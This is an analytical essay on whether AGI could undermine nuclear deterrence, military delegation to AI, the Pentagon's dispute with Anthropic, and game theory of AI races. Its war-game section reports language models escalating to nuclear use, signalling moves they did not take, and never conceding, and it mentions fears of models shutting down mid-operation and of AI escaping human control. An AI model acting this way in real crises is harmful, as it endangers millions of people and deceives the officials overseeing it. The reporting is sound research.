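The attacker also has to hit the launcher before it moves away. In half an hour, roughly the flight time of a missile between the United States and Russia or China, a truck driving at 40 kilometres an hour can get up to 20 kilometres away. If it can drive in any direction, it could be anywhere in an area of about 1,250 square kilometres. A missile that arrives in ten minutes reduces that area to about 140 square kilometres. Pimpale says submarine-launched missiles on low trajectories could travel 2,000 kilometres in that time.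 Roads would shrink the area further, and the attacker could fire several warheads at it.

The defender has cheap ways to respond. It can put netting over roads, build decoy trucks or move launchers under cloud cover. In a war, it could also shoot down satellites. Doubling the launchers' speed quadruples the area the attacker has to cover. None of this requires AI as good as the attacker's. Continuous tracking and missiles that can change course in flight would overcome some of these measures, but the tracking would have to work for every launcher at once while the defender tried to disrupt it.

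### Near-perfect missile defence

A missile defence has to detect a launch, track perhaps hundreds of objects moving at 20 times the speed of sound, distinguish warheads from decoys and hit the warheads, all in less than half an hour. Winter-Levy mentioned a cost of around $3.5 trillion over 20 years for an American system that might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's.

Even a very good defence could let some warheads through. Suppose one submarine escapes a first strike and launches 200 warheads. If the defence stops 99% of them, about two still arrive on average, and the chance that none does is only 13%. Even if it stops 99.9%, the chance that none arrives is only 82%. Firing several interceptors at each warhead helps against random misses. If each interceptor hits 80% of the time, all three interceptors fired at a warhead will miss less than 1% of the time. But if the radar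 misidentifies a decoy as the warhead, all three will target the decoy.

The strongest argument that AI could change this is that it could make interceptors cheaper than the missiles they stop. Pimpale imagines a $1 million missile and a $10 million interceptor, so the defender loses any race to build more. If AI cut the interceptor's price to $100,000 and the other side's missiles still cost $1 million, the defender would win. The United States could then put tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit.

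Pimpale predicts that AI could cut military costs tenfold, but this example requires the interceptor's price to fall a hundredfold. A tenfold cut would only make the interceptor as expensive as the missile, and decoys would still be cheaper than either. Even a tenfold cut is ambitious. At the two rocket companies whose accounts Pimpale examines, research and administration make up between half and just over two-thirds of spending, so removing them entirely would cut the cost of rockets only two- or threefold.

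### Cyber attack on nuclear command

An attacker might block the order to use nuclear weapons rather than destroy the weapons. American nuclear command, control and communications consist of more than 150 systems, including warning satellites, radars, command posts and radio links. AI could find flaws in their software, which makes attacking these systems the most plausible way for a state with only a short lead to undermine deterrence.

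An attack on nuclear communications would remove the threat of retaliation only if it cut every route by which an order could reach the submarines and missile crews. Some command bunkers are 700 metres underground, and command aircraft provide another route. The networks use different frequencies and software, and some do not use digital technology. British submarines carry a letter from the prime minister that may tell the commander to retaliate if Britain has been destroyed. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to pass on launch authority if its leadership was dead. Cutting communications might therefore delay retaliation without preventing it.

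A delay could still help an attacker that needed another hour to find the remaining launchers. The attacker would have to keep its access to the networks secret until then, because the victim might interpret an intrusion as the start of a nuclear attack. The attacker also could not test its malware on the real target. Horowitz notes that some states mix nuclear and conventional command systems, so an attack meant only to win a conventional battle could also threaten the nuclear forces.

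### Fearon's case that deterrence will survive

Fearon argues that AGI could undo the nuclear revolution only by making possible a disarming first strike or a nearly perfect defence, and that neither is likely. He compares much of the debate to Calvinball, the comic-strip game in which players make up the rules as they go along. He argues that if AGI could hack a state's nuclear command system, the state would disconnect the system. He has no answer to the possibility that AGI could brainwash the people who run it, but he thinks we would then probably have several more serious problems than nuclear weapons.

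Fearon thinks we can still put some bounds on what AGI could do. A general can choose a plan of attack by tossing a coin in a private room, and no amount of intelligence could predict the result. The same applies to a launcher whose crew picks its next hiding place at random. Decoys make an attack harder by giving the attacker's sensors more objects to identify. Fearon draws on Edward Geist, who wrote *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* and argues that even quantum computers may be unable to combine the sensor data needed for a disarming strike.

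Fearon recommends guarding against hacking with stricter air-gapping, which means keeping a system physically disconnected from outside networks. Submarines and trucks cannot stay connected to a cable, so some orders must still travel by radio. He suggests protecting these orders with encryption combined with printed tables of random codes. The tables should withstand the kind of discovery that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December, because a truly random code has no mathematical pattern to exploit.

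If missile defences became nearly perfect, states could deliver nuclear weapons in other ways. Russia is developing Poseidon, a long-range nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because of concern about American missile defence. A state could also hide warheads on the seabed or in remote orbits, or smuggle small devices into the enemy's country, much as traffickers smuggle drugs. If AGI made submarines easy to detect in the oceans, the United States could put missile submarines in Lake Superior, out of reach of enemy navies.

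Finally, nobody can hold a realistic test of a disarming strike. The attack would depend on thousands of sensors, missiles and people, all working on the same day against an enemy trying to confuse them. A plan with a thousand essential steps, each 99.9% reliable, would succeed only 37% of the time. AGI could run simulations, but these would rest on guesses about the enemy, and nobody could check the predicted odds.

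I find this last argument the most persuasive because it doesn't depend on any particular technology. An attacker could test parts of the plan, such as by practising on its own submarines, but it could find out whether the whole plan worked only by starting a nuclear war. The argument from randomness is weaker, because a coin toss keeps a launcher's destination secret until the truck sets off but doesn't help against a satellite that can follow the truck there.

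### The case that superintelligence could disarm a rival

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence would probably give a state a decisive enough advantage to destroy a rival's nuclear deterrent. In his account, better sensors would find even the quietest submarines. Millions or billions of mouse-sized drones would cross the border undetected and sabotage nuclear forces. Robot factories would produce thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. He adds that in a fast intelligence explosion, a lead of a few months might be enough.

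*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) is more cautious. It distinguishes "subnuclear dominance", in which a state can overpower its rivals but nuclear deterrence still holds, from a "strategic monopoly", in which deterrence no longer holds. A state might gain a monopoly by tracking submarines, pinpointing mobile launchers or building a missile shield, or through "unknown unknowns", weapons that nobody has thought of yet. The paper presents these as possibilities and does not work out how a strike that relied on them would succeed.

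The speed of AI-driven research is a more serious problem for Fearon's argument than any item on these lists, because countermeasures also take time. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) notes that construction of the first Columbia-class submarine formally began in 2020 and should finish in 2031. Even modest changes to American warheads typically take a decade. If AI produced a new way to find submarines every two years, the defender could not redesign its fleet in time. Decoys, netting and different patrol routes would be much quicker, so the outcome might depend on whether these simple measures were enough. The attacker would also face delays, because it would have to build its satellites, interceptors and mouse-sized drones. A rival would probably notice tens of thousands of interceptors going into orbit.

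A deeper objection is that we can't set limits on what something far more intelligent than ourselves could do. Rendall and colleagues suggest that speculating about whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power might be like gorillas wondering how humans could defeat them. The gorillas would never think of a rifle. This is a good reason not to be certain that deterrence will survive, but it gives us no way to know which weapon would end it or when, so it can't show that a lead of any particular length would be enough.

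Even if a superintelligence did find a way, a president would still have to decide whether to believe it. Lalwani imagines an AI system reporting to the president, with complete certainty, where all of China's nuclear weapons are. If nobody can understand its reasoning, nobody can check the claim, and a mistake could kill millions of people. Most leaders would presumably refuse to take that risk, unless they expected the other side to strike first.

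On present evidence, a short lead in AGI is unlikely to let a state carry out a reliable disarming strike against the United States, Russia or China. A cyber attack would probably only delay retaliation, and the hardware to find or intercept their nuclear weapons takes years to build. I would be less confident if one side led by many years and could automate its factories, or if the target had only a few submarines.

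### Why fear alone is dangerous

A state has to be almost sure of success before it launches a disarming strike, but its rival needs only a modest doubt about its own deterrent to start taking precautions. If Chinese leaders thought there was a 10% chance that the United States could destroy their whole deterrent, they could hardly ignore it, even though no rational American president would attack with those odds. AGI could therefore change how states handle their nuclear weapons long before it made a first strike possible, and perhaps even if it never did.

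An obvious precaution against a disarming strike is to build more weapons, so that more survive. The rival then has more warheads aimed at it and may expand its own arsenal. *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (Kimball, 2026) reports that the United States, China and Russia are already seeking to upgrade their arsenals to close what they see as gaps in deterrence. Larger arsenals make a disarming strike harder, but they are expensive and would make a war more destructive.

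A state can also adopt launch on warning, which means firing its missiles when sensors report an attack, before any warhead has landed. A government that expects half its missiles to survive can wait to find out whether the report is true, but one that expects to lose nearly all of them has perhaps half an hour to decide, or ten minutes if the missiles come from a nearby submarine. In 1983 a Soviet warning system falsely reported an American attack. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) warns that states moving towards hair-trigger alert would have to take increasingly ambiguous signs of attack seriously.

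Leaders who fear that an attack could kill them or cut their communications may also give commanders advance authority to launch. This makes retaliation more certain, but it lets more people start a nuclear war, including a commander who has lost contact with the capital and wrongly assumes it has been attacked. Horowitz expects states that doubt they could retaliate after a nuclear attack to take more risks with AI in their nuclear forces, possibly including in launch decisions.

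These precautions are most dangerous in a crisis. Each side may consider striking first because it fears that the other is about to, and each can see that the other has the same reason. Fearon thinks a planned disarming strike is unlikely but considers this mutual fear a more plausible danger. It can arise even when both governments want to avoid war.

A worried state has safer options. Decoys, quieter submarines and better-protected communications help its weapons survive without reducing the time its leaders have to check a warning. AI might give them a few more minutes by recognising a real launch sooner. But a government can order launch on warning almost immediately, whereas a new submarine takes a decade, so a state that suddenly feared a rival's AGI might well choose the more dangerous precaution first.

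## Handing military decisions to AI

Launch on warning leaves leaders only minutes to decide, which gives them a reason to automate more of the process. Conventional war creates the same pressure. A force gains an advantage by finding a target, choosing a weapon and firing before its enemy can, so when one side automates one of these steps, the other has a reason to automate it too. Rendall and colleagues expect a race to AGI to accelerate this trend and leave less time for decisions in a crisis.

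Suppose two navies confront each other, and each takes half an hour to respond to the other's moves. If their presidents need an hour to reach each other by phone, the navies can make two moves before the call begins. If both navies automate their decisions and respond in five minutes, they can make 12 moves, and if they respond in ten seconds, they can make 360. The escalation speeds up because each navy is trying not to be slower than the other, even though neither president chose to speed it up.

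A ship under missile attack has seconds to respond, while a government deciding whether to go to war usually has days. A state could therefore, in principle, automate the ship's defences and leave the decision about war to people. But the cabinet will have fewer options if automated forces have already sunk several ships by the time it meets.

### Four degrees of human control

An air-defence battery that detects an unknown aircraft could use AI in four ways:

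- Advice. The system identifies the aircraft as hostile and recommends firing. An officer decides what to do, and may do something the system never suggested.
- Human approval of each action. The system selects the target and prepares the shot, but it cannot fire until a person authorises that particular shot. People often call this having a human "in the loop".
- Human supervision. The system fires on its own unless a person stops it in time (a human "on the loop").
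- Full autonomy. Once someone has switched the system on, it selects and attacks targets without anyone watching who could intervene.

The difference between approval and supervision shows when the officer is distracted or unsure. Under approval, nothing happens. Under supervision, the missile goes.

These categories describe who has the final say, but not how carefully that person decides. An officer who has to approve 100 targets an hour has 36 seconds for each, and may stop checking after the system has been right a few hundred times. Advice from an AI can also be decisive if it determines which options a commander sees. A promise to keep a human in the loop therefore means little unless it is clear how much time and independent information that human will have.

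### General-purpose models in the US military

The US military uses commercial language models mainly for analysis and office work. They run in classified systems such as Maven, a data platform operated by Palantir, and on GenAI.mil, an unclassified platform for staff. Anthropic's Claude helped sort and analyse intelligence in Maven until the Pentagon replaced it, according to the Korean journalist 정 (2026), in *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*. Vincent (2026) reports in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said in September that Maven's users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found xAI's Grok "way faster than both".

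Some staff find the tools more useful than others do. One official told Vincent that subordinates must run every piece of work through AI at least once before bringing it in. Another said that 20 minutes with Claude at home achieved as much as four hours on government systems, because GenAI.mil did not allow the official to build agents or connect the model to an inbox. The military is trying to change this, and in July it trained sailors in Hawaii to build AI agents.

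All of these uses are closer to advice than to autonomous action. The software that guides Ukrainian drones over their last few hundred metres comes closer to carrying out an attack itself, but it is narrow AI trained only for that task. General-purpose models could still influence who gets attacked, because they help sort which reports an analyst reads first.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

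The biggest public argument about the limits of military AI began over a contract between Anthropic and the US Defense Department. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security work, but its contracts still ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare". In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept such a term. Anthropic refused on the 26th. On 3 March Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply chain risk, and three days later the department ordered its removal within 180 days. These dates come from the later court opinion, as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

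Anthropic said AI was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that domestic mass surveillance violated fundamental rights. The Pentagon said it needed software it could use for all lawful purposes, and that a supplier's restrictions could compromise an operation. The dispute was partly about reliability, because Anthropic feared that a model would act wrongly without a human to stop it and the Pentagon feared that a model would stop working during a battle.

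Hegseth had made the two designations under different laws, and courts have ruled differently on them. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one designation as unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's views on AI safety. She also blocked President Trump's government-wide ban on the company and Hegseth's order that military contractors stop doing business with it. The Pentagon could still choose another supplier, as *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority rejected the retaliation claim and took seriously the "deeply sobering prospect" that overly constrained models might shut down unexpectedly, according to *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (Reuters, 2026).

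Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. The petition was apparently still undecided on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it. In the meantime, Anthropic remains excluded from the supply chain of the Pentagon, which had stopped using Claude by early October.

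The courts have considered whether the government may exclude or punish a supplier, but not how much control people should keep over weapons. The case also shows how little one company can do to preserve that control. Anthropic says its refusal cost it billions of dollars in lost business. The Pentagon also lost several months of work, but the military went on using language models from other firms. Michael said the mistake had been to rely on a single model. Having several suppliers will make it easier for the Pentagon to replace the next one that objects.

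### Language models as leaders in a crisis

In 2024, Rivera and colleagues tested how language models behave in simulated crises by having them play invented countries in a war game. According to the summary in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), most of the models escalated and some entered arms races, which in rare cases ended in nuclear use. The escalation was sudden and followed no reliable pattern. The same year, Lamparth and colleagues compared models with human national security experts in a US–China war game and found that the models could be more aggressive.

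In *AI Arms and Influence*, Kenneth Payne (2026) of King's College London ran a more elaborate simulation with newer models. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played against each other as leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, and then simultaneously chose a public signal and an actual move, which did not have to match. The 30 possible moves ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the simulation replaced a move with a more escalatory one, and only the side that had made the move knew it was an accident.

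The table shows how often each model reached or passed three levels of escalation.

| Model | Tactical nuclear use | Threat of a strategic nuclear strike | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Each model appeared 14 times, counting both sides of its game against itself, so one appearance changes a model's percentage by about seven points. GPT-5.2 never chose all-out war, but it twice chose a lower nuclear option that the accident rule raised to the maximum. Gemini chose all-out war once, by the fourth turn. Some of the tactical nuclear use may also have been accidental, since 86% of the games had at least one accident.

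No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing. The mildest move any model made was to return to the starting position, which accounted for 6.9% of choices. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear moves.

Deadlines seemed to matter a great deal. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons 17% of the time and never won. When there was a deadline, it used them in every game and won 75% of the time. The games with deadlines also had different crisis stories, so Payne cannot fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the story. Someone who tested GPT-5.2 only without deadlines might have concluded that it was too passive to be dangerous.

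Jensen and colleagues, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the company Scale AI, tested models with short questions instead of long games. They gave eight American and Chinese models 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and varied details such as which country the model was advising. In the escalation scenarios, the model had to choose between not escalating, threatening or using conventional force, and threatening or using nuclear weapons. Each model answered every version five times, for a total of about 380,000 answers. The models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in 8% (ERNIE) to 23% (GLM) of their answers to these scenarios; both of those models are Chinese. Every model chose actual nuclear use less than 2% of the time, and Claude never chose it.

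Models used nuclear weapons in most of Payne's games but in hardly any of these answers, partly because a game offers many chances to use them. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, and a model with an independent 2% chance of using nuclear weapons on each turn would do so in about 28% of 16-turn games. The rest of the gap is presumably because, in the games, an opponent escalates too, some crises have a deadline, and one side wins.

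### What the simulations can and cannot show

The percentages do not estimate how likely AI is to start a nuclear war. A real military system would have its own instructions and documents, and people would question its advice. Payne's models played leaders with assigned personalities, and some were told that an opportunity might never return. The multiple-choice questions left out much of what diplomats do, such as consulting allies or sending a private message. When Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above" to a sample of the escalation questions, models chose it in 12 of 64 answers, often to combine options or attach conditions. There were no expert answers for comparison, so nobody knows whether people would have threatened nuclear force less often. Both studies used models whose developers have since released better ones.

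The simulations are better evidence about consistency. In the benchmark, all five answers to the same escalation question agreed only 43% of the time. For 24% of the questions, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A staff officer who asked once could not tell that asking again might produce the opposite advice. Repeating the question would reveal the inconsistency, but consistent answers are not necessarily safe. Gemini, the most consistent model on escalation, also chose nuclear use most often.

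Models' choices also depended on which country they were advising. On average, they chose a nuclear option 31% of the time for North Korea and 10% for the United States. The gap may reflect real differences in nuclear doctrine rather than bias, since some states do threaten early use. Because the advice varies by country, a test with invented countries may not predict how a model would advise a real government.

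### Nuclear launch and the Soviet "dead hand"

Of the nine nuclear-armed states, all but North Korea and Israel have said in some form that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in November 2026 that humans should be involved in major military actions, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The United States and China had reached a similar understanding about nuclear weapons two years earlier. Such promises still allow AI to interpret the warnings a president acts on.

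Rendall and colleagues doubt that every nuclear power would keep to this limit, and cite the Soviet "dead hand" as a precedent for automating launch decisions. By most accounts, Soviet leaders would activate the system, called Perimeter, in a crisis. If its sensors then detected nuclear explosions on Soviet territory and it had lost contact with the high command, it gave launch authority to a small crew in a deep bunker. The crew could fire rockets that would broadcast launch orders to the surviving missiles.

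Perimeter, the Soviet nuclear launch system nicknamed "Dead Hand", left the final decision to a human crew, so it is a weaker precedent for handing launch decisions to a machine than its nickname suggests. But the crew would have had little reason to refuse to launch, because everything they knew would have indicated that their country had been destroyed, and most of that information would have come from Perimeter itself.

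A weaker state might want such a system more than a superpower would. If it has few weapons and expects an enemy to kill its leaders or cut their communications, automation could make retaliation more certain. It could also make threats more believable, because a rival may doubt that a president would order a suicidal retaliation, whereas fear would not stop a machine. Payne cites experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz which suggest that nuclear threats backed by automated systems may be more credible for this reason. But the system can only add credibility if the rival knows about it, and the Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret.

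Some also argue that a dead hand makes a crisis safer. Leaders who are sure that retaliation will follow even if they die can wait when a warning is ambiguous. This works only if the automated system almost never makes a mistake and leaders trust it enough to wait.

False alarms are a problem even for a very accurate warning system. Suppose a system always detects a real attack and gives a false alarm on only one day in 10,000. If the chance of an attack on an ordinary day is one in a million, only about 1% of its alarms will be real. In a severe crisis, that chance might rise to one in 1,000, and about 91% of alarms would be real. Whether to believe an alarm therefore depends mostly on the political situation, which the sensors do not measure. In the Soviet false alarm of 1983, the duty officer Stanislav Petrov disbelieved the warning partly because it showed only a few missiles, and a real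 American attack would probably have used many more.

An AI system could take the political situation into account, but leaders might then rely on it too much. Rendall and colleagues note that AI short of superintelligence could overlook things that people grasp intuitively, repeat biases in its training data, or fall for an adversary's manipulation. Manipulation is especially worrying for nuclear warning, because an enemy, or a third party that wanted two rivals to fight, could design false evidence to fool the system, and officials with ten minutes to decide would find the deception hard to notice.

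### The case that AI could reduce misperception

People also make terrible mistakes in crises because they get tired and angry and see hostile intent where there is only confusion. Rendall and colleagues acknowledge that AGI might be less subject to these limits, and that even delegating some decisions to it could make those decisions more rational. An AI adviser could point out that a rival's troop movement looks like a response to the government's own military exercise, or search for innocent explanations that a frightened cabinet had missed.

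Payne's games offer some support for this. In one game, Claude recognised that both sides might be mistaking defensive preparations for a first strike, and it de-escalated. The models also predicted their opponents fairly well in games without a deadline, but under deadlines they sometimes failed badly. On the last turn of one game, Gemini noted that GPT-5.2 often did not do what it had announced, and predicted a conventional mobilisation, but GPT-5.2 chose a nuclear campaign. Better understanding of an opponent also does not necessarily lead to restraint. In another game, Claude recognised that it was in a dangerous spiral and escalated anyway to avoid looking weak.

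AI is more likely to help when leaders use it to gain time to think. If they have ten minutes to respond to a warning and software cuts the time needed to check it from six minutes to one, they have nine minutes left to think instead of four. The checks should draw on separate sensors, so that one fault cannot corrupt all of them. But the same software would also let a government respond five minutes sooner, and a government that expected its rival to do so might feel it had to do the same.

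## Why rivals race even when racing endangers both

Two governments can each make the best choice open to them and still both end up worse off than they could have been. This happens when navies automate their responses for fear of being slower, and it may be happening in the race to build AGI. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can show when this happens. It can't show how dangerous AGI is or how much a government cares about winning, so modelers have to assume both. Differences in those assumptions are the main reason models of the AI race reach opposite conclusions.

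### A game with two states

Suppose two equally capable states must each decide, without knowing the other's decision, whether to race towards AGI or pause. Winning the race is worth 10 to a state and losing it is worth −5. If both pause, each gets 5. If only one races, it wins, and if both race, each has an even chance of winning. Racing may also cause a catastrophe, such as AI that escapes human control, which lowers both states' payoffs by 100, whichever one caused it. These numbers are only illustrative. The table shows a state's average payoff at different levels of risk.

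| Risk of catastrophe | Both pause | It races, rival pauses | It pauses, rival races | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% if anyone races | 5 | 8.9 | −6.0 | 1.5 |
| 5% if anyone races | 5 | 4.5 | −9.8 | −2.6 |
| 5% with one racer, 15% with two | 5 | 4.5 | −9.8 | −12.9 |

For example, a state that races alone at a 1% risk gets 10 in 99% of cases and −100 in the other 1%, for an average of 8.9.

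At a 1% risk, racing is better whatever the rival does. If the rival pauses, a state gets 8.9 by racing and 5 by pausing; if the rival races, it gets 1.5 by racing and loses 6 by pausing. So both states race and get 1.5 each, though each would get 5 if both paused. This is a *prisoner's dilemma*. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, defines such a game as one in which defecting is always a player's best choice, even though both players prefer joint cooperation to joint defection.

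At a 5% risk, the game is no longer a prisoner's dilemma. A state that races against a pausing rival now gets only 4.5, so if each expects the other to pause, neither has a reason to race. The game changes at a risk of about 4.5%, where racing alone is worth exactly 5. But if the rival races, racing is still better than pausing, because the catastrophe would hit both states anyway and the racer has a chance of winning. Mutual pausing and mutual racing are therefore both stable, and the outcome depends on what each state expects of the other. Katzke and Futerman (2024) call this a trust dilemma and argue that the race to superintelligence is one.

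The higher the risk, the less a state needs to trust its rival before pausing. At a 5% risk, a state should pause only if it is at least 93% sure that its rival will too, because it gains 0.5 if both pause and loses about 7 if it pauses alone. The threshold falls to 53% at a 10% risk and 26% at a 20% risk.

If a second racer raises the risk from 5% to 15%, a state whose rival is already racing can expect −9.8 if it stays out and −12.9 if it joins. Pausing is then better whatever the rival does, so neither state needs to trust the other. With these payoffs, pausing remains the better choice whenever a second racer raises the risk above about 12%.

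A second state in the race might add danger because two systems could then go wrong, or because each state skips tests to stay ahead of the other. But if one state would be just as reckless without a rival, the other gains little by holding back. A government deciding whether to pause therefore needs to estimate both how dangerous AGI is and how much of that danger its own participation adds.

The closest published version of this game is RAND's *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, in which Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) let two countries choose between a baseline strategy and a faster one that neglects risk. They assume that exactly one country will develop AGI and that both see the benefits and risks in the same way. If the advantage of being first exceeds the perceived drawbacks of hurrying, both countries hurry. If the drawbacks are greater, both may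 still hurry, but cooperation also becomes a stable outcome. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also finds that shared risks that build up over time could create conditions for cooperation.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, find a similar pattern in a much richer model. Two AI companies adjust their speed continuously while safety research advances at a steady rate. Whenever the more capable company is ahead of safety research, a disaster may end both companies' profits. An equilibrium is a situation in which neither company gains by changing course alone. When the risk of disaster is low, racing is the only equilibrium. At intermediate risk, racing and restraint are both equilibria, and at high risk only restraint is. Faster safety research favours restraint, but a race can remain possible even when safety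 research advances almost as fast as AI can. Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to the United States and China.

The size of the prize matters as much as the risk. *Against racing to AGI* points out that losing would be much less frightening if AGI gave no decisive strategic advantage, because other countries could catch up in time. If winning were worth only 6 in the game above, a joint pause would be stable even at a risk as low as 1%.

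### How a close race wears away safety

States and companies choose how careful to be as well as whether to race. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of this choice. Each team has some level of capability and picks a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI works as intended with a probability equal to the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival's AI succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

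Suppose the teams know each other's capability and the leader is ahead by D. If the leader chooses safety s and the follower accepts defeat, the follower can expect s(1 − e). To win instead, the follower has to lower its own safety to just below s − D, and its AI would then succeed with a probability of almost s − D. It accepts defeat as long as

s(1 − e) ≥ s − D, which simplifies to s ≤ D/e.

The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing, so it chooses a safety level of D/e, or full safety if D/e is greater than 1. This matches the paper's formula.

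With a lead of 0.2 and full enmity, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2, so there is an 80% chance of disaster. If the leader chose 0.5 instead, the follower could drop to just under 0.3 and win the race, and it would prefer a 30% chance of success to certain defeat. At half that enmity, the leader can raise its safety level to 0.4. The follower's payoff would then be 0.2 from losing and slightly less than 0.2 from undercutting, so it lets the leader win. In both cases the follower builds nothing, but the leader accepts a higher risk of disaster because the follower might undercut it.

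The model produces such high risks because it assumes that teams can always go faster by giving up safety. If some precautions take no extra time, or if customers and generals refuse to use unreliable systems, a team would keep those precautions even when the teams are tied. The model is therefore more useful for showing what makes a race more or less dangerous than for estimating the chance of disaster.

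### A lead as a margin for safety

The formula supports a common argument for racing, that a large lead gives a state time to be cautious. In the model, the leader can take full safety precautions once its lead is at least as large as the enmity between the teams. A state a year ahead of its rival could spend months testing a system and still finish first, whereas a state a week ahead could not. Leopold Aschenbrenner wants the United States to keep a healthy lead partly for this reason.

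In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the leader can also stop. In the equilibrium they call pacing, the leading company advances to a chosen distance beyond what safety research can handle, then pauses until either safety research or its rival catches up. The leader therefore uses its lead to wait, but it may accept some danger first.

The argument has several weaknesses. If two rivals race equally hard to gain a safety margin, they may end up level, and the formula gives a safety level of zero when there is no lead. A state may also increase its lead in ways that make its rival more hostile, such as by cutting off the rival's supply of chips. If the lead doubles from 0.2 to 0.4 while enmity doubles from 0.5 to 1, the leader's safety stays at 0.4. The trailing state might even attack the leader's programme, an option these models leave out.

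A leader also has to know how far ahead it is and be willing to slow down. One that has a lead of 0.2 but believes it is 0.1 will be half as safe as it could be. One that sees its lead as a chance to win more decisively may not slow down at all. A lead therefore lets a state be more careful, but a race to gain it may reduce safety more than the lead later improves it.

### More teams and more information

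Adding teams usually makes the race more dangerous, because the best two are then likely to be closer in capability. Information can also make it more dangerous. The table uses the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues for teams with full enmity when capability matters fairly strongly, meaning that the gap between the best and worst possible team is twice what a team could gain by dropping all its precautions.

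| What the teams know | Risk of disaster, two teams | Risk of disaster, five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even their own | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Two teams that know nothing about either side's progress have little reason to cut corners on safety. Doing so slightly improves a team's chance of winning, but it also makes its AI more dangerous if it would have won anyway. Once the teams learn that they are nearly level, a small cut in safety could decide the race, so both have a reason to make one.

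Both effects have exceptions. When teams know only their own capability, the weak ones cut corners most. In that case, if capability matters a lot, adding teams can make the race slightly safer, because the winner is less likely to be weak. And when enmity is low and cutting corners brings a large advantage, teams can be safer if they know everyone's capability than if they know only their own, because a team with a small lead knows it is ahead.

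Fudenberg and Koh view openness much more favourably. They consider companies that can each hide their latest capabilities for a fixed time before deploying them. A longer delay lets a company build a bigger lead before its rival notices, which makes abandoning a mutual slowdown more tempting.

The disagreement comes from timing. Armstrong and colleagues let teams choose once, so knowing that a rival is close can only tempt them to cut corners. Fudenberg and Koh let companies respond to each other, so information also allows them to punish cheating by speeding up again. The United States and China can respond to each other over years, so the newer model is more realistic on this point. But the older one could still apply to the last few weeks of a race, when there would be no time to respond.

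### Whether a greater danger slows the race

It seems natural that states would slow down if the possible catastrophe were bad enough. Three papers from 2026 give very different answers.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, argue that a moratorium on superintelligence can be in a state's own interest. In their model, two states each choose to race or pause. A state that races and wins has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, a figure they base on surveys of experts. A state that pauses avoids this risk and can still win, but is less likely to. So "pausing" here is closer to developing with maximum precautions than to stopping completely. The crucial quantity is C, the harm from a catastrophe as a multiple of the value of a safe win.

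The paper's formulas give two thresholds for a race between equally capable states in which the winner gets everything and capability largely decides who wins. If C is below about 1.6, racing is the only stable outcome. If C is between 1.6 and 8.9, pausing together and racing together are both stable, as in the 5% game above. If C is higher than 8.9, each state should pause whatever the other does. When the outcome of the race is more uncertain, the thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 2.2, because cutting corners gives a smaller advantage.

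The result changes if one state is ahead. Suppose its lead gives it an 88% chance of winning when both pause, and C is 2.5. The leader then pauses, but the trailing state races, because racing raises its chance of winning from 12% to 38%. The chance of a catastrophe, which now comes entirely from the trailing state, is 15% of that 38%, or nearly 6%. Once C exceeds about 3.6, the trailing state also prefers to pause. Whether a lead makes the world safer therefore depends partly on how much the trailing state fears a catastrophe.

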